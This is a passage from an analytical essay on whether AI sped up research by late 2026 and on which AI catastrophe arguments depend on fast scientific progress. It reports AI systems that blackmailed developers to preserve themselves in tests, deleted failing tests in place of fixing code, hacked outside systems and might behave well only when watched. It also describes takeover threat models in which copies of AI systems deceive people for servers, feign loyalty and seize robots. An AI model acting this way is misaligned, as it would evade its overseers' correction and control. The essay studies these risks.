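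In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. The company sounded less certain in a private version of that report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference matters because a doubling caused by AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

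AI models had also started improving faster once before, when AI could do little research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies started training models to reason at length. Two of its three other measures showed a similar change. The third, a set of coding problems that allowed only five attempts and no tools, did not, and Epoch AI suggests this is because the problems were unlike the work companies were training for. Faster improvement is therefore not by itself evidence of a software feedback loop. The earlier speedup also means that models were already improving quickly during METR's baseline period.

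METR's better-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. It used to double every seven months, but with the 2025 models it doubled about every three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. But the measurements have become very noisy. Understanding AI notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

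### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained why the day after it appeared, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on computing power and algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold.

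Her assumption is nearly the same as one in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote on physical inputs. She takes a square root, which is an exponent of 0.5, and their exponents multiply to 0.525 (0.75 × 0.7). On either assumption, researchers who do everything ten times as fast make discoveries only about three times as fast, and that advantage shrinks as ideas get harder to find. AI research is also an unusually favourable case, because its experiments run on computers. Fields that have to wait for the results of experiments on mice would presumably gain less.

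The tenfold figure is an inference, though, and the twelvefold one is a self-report. Self-reports have a poor record. In a trial in early 2025, software developers believed AI had sped them up, but they took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use it. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, it thought developers were probably faster by then but could say little about how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

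Code output is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding once took half their time and each line is worth as much as it used to be, METR (2026) calculates that they are about 2.8 times as productive. Earlier self-reports gave gains of about two and four times, but METR (2026) warned readers to treat both figures with great caution.

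### OpenAI's loss curve and Google's denial

OpenAI's evidence looks more dramatic. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the loss of 13 models on a sample of the company's code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies use this measure to set shared safety limits. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the three years before.

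A backlog of delayed work could explain much of this. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman describing a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The loss fell by an average of about 0.045 a year since 2022. Steady progress at that rate would produce a similar break if the results were delayed and then arrived together. If gw is right, the curve should flatten once the delayed work is finished.

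The early part of the curve may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. The tokenization change came in 2024, so it could distort the slow stretch but would not explain a break in 2026.

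Loss also doesn't track everything a model can do, so the factor of seven doesn't show that models are becoming capable seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve in reply and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader capability indices show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs.

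In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company credited its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Seven weeks later its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless AI's help grew quickly that autumn or by "major" he meant less than a measurable change in pace.

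### Mathematics and software flaws

The strongest evidence of acceleration is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. Mathematicians and their AI systems were now resolving these problems at an annual rate of 64, 16 times that record.

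One of the results is the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October and formalized it in the proof-checking language Lean the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Another result, by Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable, is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

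The ranking measures how famous a problem is, and AI companies have reason to spend more computing power on famous problems because solving them brings more publicity. The rate for ordinary mathematics could therefore be lower, though it could also be higher, since problems usually become famous because they are hard.

This evidence is also very recent. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) checked five established lists of open problems and found only three AI-assisted solutions that year, which it called weak evidence of acceleration. In the same month, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve about 99 per cent of current questions by the end of the year. His prediction was much too fast, since most of the 100 best-known problems were still open in December, but METR's cautious assessment was also out of date within months.

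In its August study, METR found the sharpest change in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The last column of the table is an estimate based on each project keeping up its pace for the rest of the year.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
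| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

These counts depend on how hard people look for flaws, and companies have spent heavily on looking. Less serious flaws also account for much of the growth. Across all software, the number of newly disclosed flaws rose 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, but the number known to have been exploited rose only 10 per cent. Exploitation can come months or years after discovery, so the gap might close.

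Some fields with checkable results have not sped up. METR examined seven long-running records of algorithmic progress, including the chess engine Stockfish and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found no clear change of pace in any of them. Its researchers called this a puzzle because AI seems well suited to such work. They suggested that people may have spent less on it than on security, or that AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries private. In October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply integers in very slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). This was a major theoretical advance, but the improvement is unlikely to make software noticeably faster.

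### Experiments and medicine

Amodei's forecast was about biology, where there is much less evidence of acceleration than in mathematics. American regulators approved 50 new drugs in 2024, so ten times that pace would be about 500 a year. Approvals have not come close to that, but it is too early for them to have done so. The models that solved famous mathematical problems date from 2026, and a drug designed with their help would at best be entering its first trials. Amodei's timetable also depends on trials taking about a year each, and there has not yet been a wave of drugs to test that.

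His own measure would answer the question sooner. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year and expects AI to raise that to ten. If major discoveries arrived at random at the old rate, a year with five or more would occur about once in 270 years. Two or three such years would therefore be convincing, but biologists would have to agree on which discoveries were major, which could take a while, as it did with CRISPR.

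Papers are the easiest thing to count across science as a whole, and their number has risen. Submissions in combinatorics to the preprint server arXiv doubled between January and July 2026. But Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers on the server in June and found that they contained no more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022. Output per author had risen, but mostly because more people shared the credit for each paper. The fastest-growing field was AI. These findings fit Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about production without progress, though Brand's data end before most of the mathematical results.

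### The economy

Axios reported in November that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. That is fast for a rich country, but investment in AI was part of the reason. Building a data centre adds to national output whether or not its computers ever contribute to a discovery.

Output per hour is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported that it was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range of annual growth over the past two years. Growth averaged 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, a century of progress in a decade means technology improves by 12.5 per cent a year.

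Even if research had sped up greatly, these figures might not show it yet. Firms take time to reorganise around new tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. A proof about waves adds nothing to national output until somebody builds a product on it, nor does a new drug until patients can buy it. Companies also pay for AI before they get much back. Sales of AI itself are growing. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading developers' revenue rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was rising at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. That is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but little evidence about whether anyone is inventing things faster.

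### The inputs since 2025

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates of input trends have mostly been accurate or too low. They assumed that the cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a drop of more than 80-fold a year. Some of that drop may be because newer models were trained on similar questions.

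If hardware for running models still grows 2.5-fold a year, a thirteenfold fall in cost lets developers run about 32 times as many copies each year, rather than 25 times as many. This hardly changes the forecast. Starting from the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, AI would match the world's ten million in 16 months instead of 17.

Algorithms may have changed more. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If Cotra is right that algorithms at Anthropic now improve two to three times as fast as before, and if they had been following that threefold trend, they now become 9 to 27 times as efficient each year. AI at Anthropic would then also have passed parity, meaning that it adds at least as much research effort as the human staff. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast depends on parity across the world's research, which nobody has measured.

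### What forecasters expect

Progress has been faster than some careful forecasters expected. According to Mowshowitz, AI-risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A model in METR's *Notes* from February 2026 predicted that AI would do 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. After the November assessment, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

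In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved his forecast earlier. Largely because of what happened in mathematics, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, who argued in 2025 that broad automation would matter more than research, remains more cautious. In a debate on 27 November, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

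These are all forecasts of AI capability. Even if Patel is right about 2030, the compression premise could still fail in medicine, because trials and laboratory work may continue to limit how fast research moves.

### What would settle it

| Field | Speed-up by December 2026 | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | About twofold at Anthropic; none significant reported by Google DeepMind in October | The same index for another year, including unreleased models from several companies |
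| Famous mathematical problems | About 16 times the best earlier year | The rate for a random sample of less famous problems |
| Software flaws | 2.5 to 11 times, depending on the project | Serious flaws found per dollar spent looking |
| Medicine | No sign of a tenfold change | Experiments per laboratory, time per trial, approvals |
| Economy | Little or none | Output from given amounts of labour and capital |

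A tenfold pace has therefore appeared only in work that a computer can check, and only for some months. It might not last even there, because the best-known problems are limited in number and a project like OpenSSL may run out of flaws that today's models can find.

AI research already has a fairly clear test for acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as two years, at some point before 2029, in which AI makes as much progress as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Companies would have to share enough internal data for someone to check. Repeating the Anthropic assessment in late 2027 would provide evidence sooner. It should find progress well above twice the old rate if AI's contribution compounds, or the pace falling back if the 2026 speedup came mostly from larger models.

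## Which catastrophe arguments need rapid scientific progress

By the end of 2026, AI research had sped up in at least one leading company, but drug development and the wider economy had not. Many of the best-known arguments for an AI catastrophe do not assume a century of progress in a decade, so the lack of a wider speedup is not a reason to postpone concern about them.

### Slowing science, then slowing AI

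We can test whether an argument depends on the compression premise by supposing that AI becomes as capable as its developers hope, but medicine, weapons and robotics advance only as fast as they did over the past century. If the conclusion still follows, the argument doesn't depend on the premise.

Next, suppose AI itself improves slowly, passing human ability over several decades with no sudden jump. If the conclusion still follows, the argument doesn't need fast AI progress either.

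An argument that lists several routes to disaster depends on rapid scientific progress only if every route does. An argument that passes both tests can still be wrong, since its other premises may be false.

### Outnumbered by human-level AI

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks whether AI could overpower humanity if it tried. He leaves aside why it would try and supposes that AI systems around the world coordinate to overthrow people. He thinks AI with roughly human abilities would be enough because there would be so much of it, whereas earlier writers such as Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence inventing irresistible weapons.

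He assumes a model that takes 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could also earn money and rent more computers.

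The AIs would need somewhere to operate where nobody could switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that they might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers and buying property for them, or pretend they were still working for the company that owned them. From there they could build large numbers of military robots, take over other people's robots by hacking, or develop biological weapons. Only the last relies on weapons research, so the argument holds even if science doesn't speed up. It also holds if AI progress is slow, because the large number of AIs comes from copying a finished model.

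The number of copies is uncertain. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would be about three million copies, still more than the number of people in the US armed forces. Slow adoption would also make a takeover harder for the AI systems. If factories and armies take decades to automate, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of institutions suggests, there will be few robots for the systems to seize.

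The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the AI systems would all join the same side. Some people hope that systems belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that separate ownership would not help if the systems cooperated against people. That is true, but it is not a reason to expect them to cooperate.

### AI that seeks power

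Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a reason why AI might turn against people. Money, computers and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any long-term goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to acquire them. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that makes plans with a good understanding of what power would let it do.
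2. They will have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. AI that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than AI that sometimes would but still looks attractive to use.
4. Some of the AI in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

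Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities multiply. Carlsmith put the combined probability at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Six premises with a 60 per cent chance each would give roughly his original figure, so a reader can think every premise more likely than not and still think the catastrophe unlikely.

None of Carlsmith's premises requires science to speed up. He treats research as one example of a skill that brings power, and new technology as one of many ways AI might gain it, along with hacking, persuasion and buying things. He warns that developing technology could take laboratories, workers and a lot of time. He also describes five kinds of dramatic AI progress, including an intelligence explosion and one developer pulling far ahead of the rest, and says that serious risks can arise without any of them.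 He does assume that AI becomes capable enough by 2070, but that was almost half a century away when he wrote.

### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, whereas Carlsmith gives a probability of 5 or 10 per cent. They argue that developers grow AI through training without understanding the result, and that the AI ends up with goals nobody chose. Those goals would lead it to take resources that people are using and to remove anyone able to stop it. Developers would have only one chance to control a system capable of defeating humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

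Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that an intelligence explosion was "load-bearing for everything that follows" and that the book barely defended it. Max Harms, a researcher at Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the AI in the book's main story can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost. In reply, Collier agreed that she had put the point too strongly, but she still thought the story made sense only if there was "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

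The dispute is about how much developers could learn from weaker systems. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, a short statement of MIRI's case, one participant compares superintelligence to a dragon that can burn down a city, and argues that raising a baby dragon safely does not prove that anyone can control the adult, even if it takes ten years to grow. A critic answers that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On this view, moving to new conditions is dangerous only if something relevant has changed, so MIRI has to say what would change once AI could take over.

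The dragon's defender then supposes that two dozen things change. Developers see early signs of 12 and anticipate another six, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise had a one in five chance of defeating their safety methods, the methods would survive all six about 26 per cent of the time. If slower progress let developers discover four more of the changes beforehand, the methods would survive the remaining two 64 per cent of the time. The one in five figure is invented, but the example shows how slower progress could greatly improve the odds and still leave a serious danger. Slow AI progress therefore weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of catastrophe more than it weakens their warning about the danger.

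Fast science would help a superintelligence win, and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* discuss technologies it might develop. But a superintelligence could also win slowly. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two routes to catastrophe in the usual argument, either of which is enough. AI might destroy humanity quickly with new technology, or it might slowly gather power and resources until people no longer controlled the future. The second route would be possible even if every new weapon took 20 years to develop.

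### Losing control without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI has to plan a takeover. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will have less reason to keep people prosperous and free.

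Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and Kulveit and colleagues say labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Most people depend on their earnings to spend. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments funded by oil revenue already tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less answerable.

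Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. Payments from the state would protect people who had lost their jobs, but would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues think people might grow richer for a time even as they lost influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until they could not afford to live.

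Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI that can eventually replace people in nearly every role, but not fast science or sudden leaps in AI. If labour's share of income started at 60% and fell by one percentage point a year, it would take 30 years to halve. The broad automation that Erdil and Barnett expect would be enough to start the process, and slow institutions would mostly delay it. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, but this is only one of many pressures they describe.

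A slow process gives people time to resist, and Jedlička (2026) thinks they would. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he complains that every reaction in scenarios of this kind makes matters worse, as if nobody would organise to protect their income and rights. He also expects people to react before the technology arrives. Customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a major social conflict. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

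Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that companies and countries that keep people in charge will lose to competitors that don't, and that companies can use their wealth to shape public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Yet many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also supports Jedlička. But voters and workers kept their power throughout the fight over tobacco, whereas a strike against AI would work only while employers still needed the strikers. People would therefore have to act fairly early even if the whole change took 50 years.

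Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another gradual route. She contrasts a single "decisive" event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into wars.

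The story includes new pathogens designed with AI, and automation that moves too fast for workers to retrain. But the pathogens play no part in the final collapse, and Kasirzadeh does not tie her general argument to any timescale. The argument does require damage to build up faster than people can repair it. Suppose each disruption removes 10 of a society's 100 points of resilience, and repairs restore five a year. One disruption every two years does no lasting harm, while one every year uses up all 100 points in 20 years. Faster AI progress could therefore turn a series of manageable disruptions into a collapse, even if science outside AI never sped up.

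Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that modern economies are so closely connected that a crisis in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid did. Covid is good evidence that crises spread, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world economy recovered within a few years.

### People using AI against other people

Of the three routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described, only exclusive access to the best AI depends on rapid progress. If progress is slow, a group six months ahead has only a slightly better system than its opponents, but if progress is very fast, the same lead could let it outwit them completely. In the other two routes, a leader could replace disobedient soldiers and officials with loyal AI over 20 years as well as over two, and a developer could hide a secret loyalty in a military system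 however slowly the technology had advanced.

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides political and military authority. An engineer might do this through a secret back door in the system. Such a coup needs extremely capable AI, but it would depend less on new science than on how many weapons and government computers the AI could already control.

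Criminals and hostile governments can also misuse technologies that exist now. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which a small drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, investigated whether its software could design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. AI was much weaker then than today, so misuse needs neither further AI progress nor a scientific boom. But designing a poison is easier than making and spreading it, and it is hard to show that existing tools could permanently harm humanity as a whole. The misuse argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion than the others.

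### The arguments that do need compressed science

The dangers that depend most on rapid scientific progress come from physical inventions. If science kept its old pace, new weapons of mass destruction would not appear in rapid succession, although a single new weapon could still be disastrous. Swarms of tiny drones are a partial exception, because engineers already know how to build them and the danger comes mainly from producing them in enormous numbers.

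*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists a race to seize the resources of space among its grand challenges. Such a race needs cheap launches and robots that can mine and build far from Earth. AI that could do any office job would not provide these by itself. If engineers developed them at the historical pace, diplomats would probably have decades to agree on who could own what.

Sudden military dominance requires both rapid AI progress and rapid weapons development. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect it usually rely on automated AI research to give one side an unbeatable lead, and then on AI to develop and operate new weapons before rivals can respond. If the weapons take 20 years, rivals have time to catch up, make alliances or attack. A lead in hacking could still be decisive without new weapons, as in the fastest version of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

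| Argument | Needs fast AI progress? | Needs fast science? | What speed adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI outnumbers people | No | No | More copies and better weapons sooner |
| AI seeks power | No | No | Less time to correct early failures |
| Superintelligence almost certainly kills everyone | Partly, for the near-certainty | No | Less practice on weaker systems |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Regulators fall further behind |
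| Accumulating disruptions | Only if harm would otherwise come slowly enough to repair | No | Less recovery between shocks |
| Coup using loyal AI staff or hidden loyalties | No | No | Less time to pass laws against it |
| Coup using exclusive access to the best AI | Yes | No | A short lead is worth more |
| Misuse of existing technology | No | No | Less time to fix weaknesses |
| Stream of new weapons of mass destruction | Only as a cause of fast science | Yes | Creates the problem |
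| Early seizure of space resources | Only as a cause of fast science and industry | Yes | Creates the problem |
| Sudden military dominance | Yes | Yes, except by hacking | Creates the problem |

Therefore, anyone convinced that clinical trials, laboratories and factories will keep science from speeding up has a good answer to the last three arguments, but not to most of the others.

### Less time to notice and correct

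Speed can greatly affect how likely a catastrophe is, even when the argument for it does not require rapid progress. Carlsmith expects weaker AI systems to misbehave in ways that people can see and stop, and he calls such incidents "warning shots". After a bad one, companies might withdraw products, governments might pass laws and researchers might find better methods. Rapid progress leaves less time for these responses. It also causes more general upheaval and turns a lead of a few months into a larger advantage for whoever has the best AI, including AI that has escaped control.

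Suppose it would take ten years, at the 2024 pace of progress, to get from the first alarming incident to AI that could do irreparable harm. At twice that pace, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic, people would have five years to respond. At ten times the pace, they would have one year. A company can withdraw a model in a day, but negotiating a treaty or building a new field of research usually takes much longer than a year.

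People who agree about nearly everything else can disagree about the danger because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. In the discussion of *The Problem*, a critic of MIRI says that three years with AI close to human level, before anything far beyond it, would make a takeover seem about a third as likely. For example, a 30 per cent risk without those years would fall to 10 per cent with them, and the remaining risk would not depend on a sudden jump. Another participant doubts that anyone can predict what those three years would be like and thinks people who plan around them are too confident.

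In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill suggests that his views on how fast AI will progress may explain much of why he is more optimistic than some other researchers. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years at current rates. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to a much larger software explosion. He puts the existential risk from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent.

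Slow progress would not guarantee a good response. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. Carlsmith also points out that developers might hide a fault while trying to remove it. If they penalise an AI system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they won't catch. More capable systems would be better at this, so visible failures could become rarer without the systems becoming any safer.

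In all these cases, the relevant speed is how fast AI itself improves. A sudden jump in AI ability would leave people little time to correct their mistakes, even if new drugs still took as long to reach patients.

### What AI systems already do

Some evidence about AI behavior does not depend on any forecast. Amadori and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic and Palisade Research in which AI systems consistently resorted to tactics such as hacking or blackmailing their developers to preserve themselves.

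Less dramatic failures occur in ordinary work. In the discussion of *The Problem*, the dragon's defender points out that Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, was deleting tests its code had failed instead of rewriting the code. Basu reported that OpenAI's models had also hacked outside systems by September 2026.

Carlsmith listed lying to people and gaining unauthorised access among the warning shots that should worry everyone. These cases support his claim that developers may deploy AI without being able to rely on how it behaves.

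The observed cases of AI systems attempting self-preservation or getting round obstacles fall far short of showing that AI could cause a catastrophe. The attempts at self-preservation happened in tests, and Amadori and colleagues say the systems were not capable enough to succeed. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. Getting round an obstacle to finish a task is also very different from gathering money, computers and allies and keeping them when people try to take them back.

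Better results in later tests would not prove that AI systems behave well outside them. Carlsmith expects sufficiently capable systems to understand what their testers are looking for, so they may behave better only when they suspect that someone is watching. To check for this, researchers would have to observe the systems in situations that the systems believe are real.

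## Does faster progress raise or lower total risk?

Compressing a century of progress into ten years would leave people less time to correct mistakes, but it would also expose them to each danger for fewer years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a technology explosion would significantly increase the yearly risk of a global catastrophe "for many years", but they do not claim that fast progress is worse overall. Yearly risk can rise without raising total risk, because a decade has only a tenth as many years as a century.

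### Risk per year and risk per century

Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.998^100, or about 82 per cent, so the total risk is about 18 per cent. If a century's worth of inventions arrives in ten years instead, the total risk over those ten years depends on how much more dangerous each year is.

| Yearly risk during the fast decade | Compared with before | Total risk over the decade |
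|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Unchanged | 2% |
| 1% | 5 times | 10% |
| 2% | 10 times | 18% |
| 4% | 20 times | 34% |

The dispute is about how steeply annual danger rises with the speed of progress. At ten times the speed, the same progress takes a tenth of the time, so total risk falls by almost half if each year is five times as dangerous, and nearly doubles if each year is twenty times as dangerous.

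People easily confuse yearly and total risk because they compare the fast decade with the next ten ordinary years, when the total risk would be only 2 per cent. That comparison is useful for judging one's own chance of surviving the next ten years. But ten ordinary years would bring only a tenth of the next century's inventions, so the comparison doesn't show whether faster progress makes humanity more likely to survive them all.

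Total risk also depends on what happens after the fast decade, since a world that sped up would live with the new technology for 90 of the next hundred years. If yearly risk rose tenfold for the decade and then returned to 0.2 per cent, the total over a hundred years would be 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent at the ordinary pace. The total for the faster world would be much lower if the decade ended in lasting safety.

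### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of danger. *State risk* comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, since one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. *Step risk* comes from making a transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk because they endanger people for as long as they exist, although the EA Forum page associates state risk with natural hazards and step risk with man-made ones.

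If all the risk in the example were state risk, compressing the century would cut the total from 18 per cent to 2. If it were all step risk, and speed did not change how dangerous each step was, the total would stay at 18 per cent. An even mix would give about 10 per cent. The total would rise above 18 per cent only if taking some steps faster made them more dangerous.

Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make the steps safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a laboratory that does safety research first and then develops AI at the original speed. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can follow the same development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety research. In the main scenario, full-speed development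 carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, and doing the safety research first reduces this to 8 per cent. The scenario's risk figures come from forecasters' judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he judged the risks that accumulate while waiting for AI (state risks) to be low compared with the risk of the transition to AI itself (a step risk), so he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined. The comparison matters because superintelligence could also reduce those other risks.

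Whether a delay lowers total risk depends less on the size of AI risk than on how much of it the delay would remove. If other risks add up to 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point. The delay lowers total risk if it cuts AI risk by more than that, which is a tenth of a 10 per cent risk but all of a 1 per cent risk. This test is much easier for a delay to pass than the one that counts deaths from disease during the wait.

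### Why growth might make the world safer

Aschenbrenner made the best-known economic case that faster progress reduces total risk, four years before he published *Situational Awareness*. In a 2020 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), he argued that as people get richer, they value their lives more and spend more on safety. Yearly risk would rise and then fall, and faster growth would make it start falling sooner.

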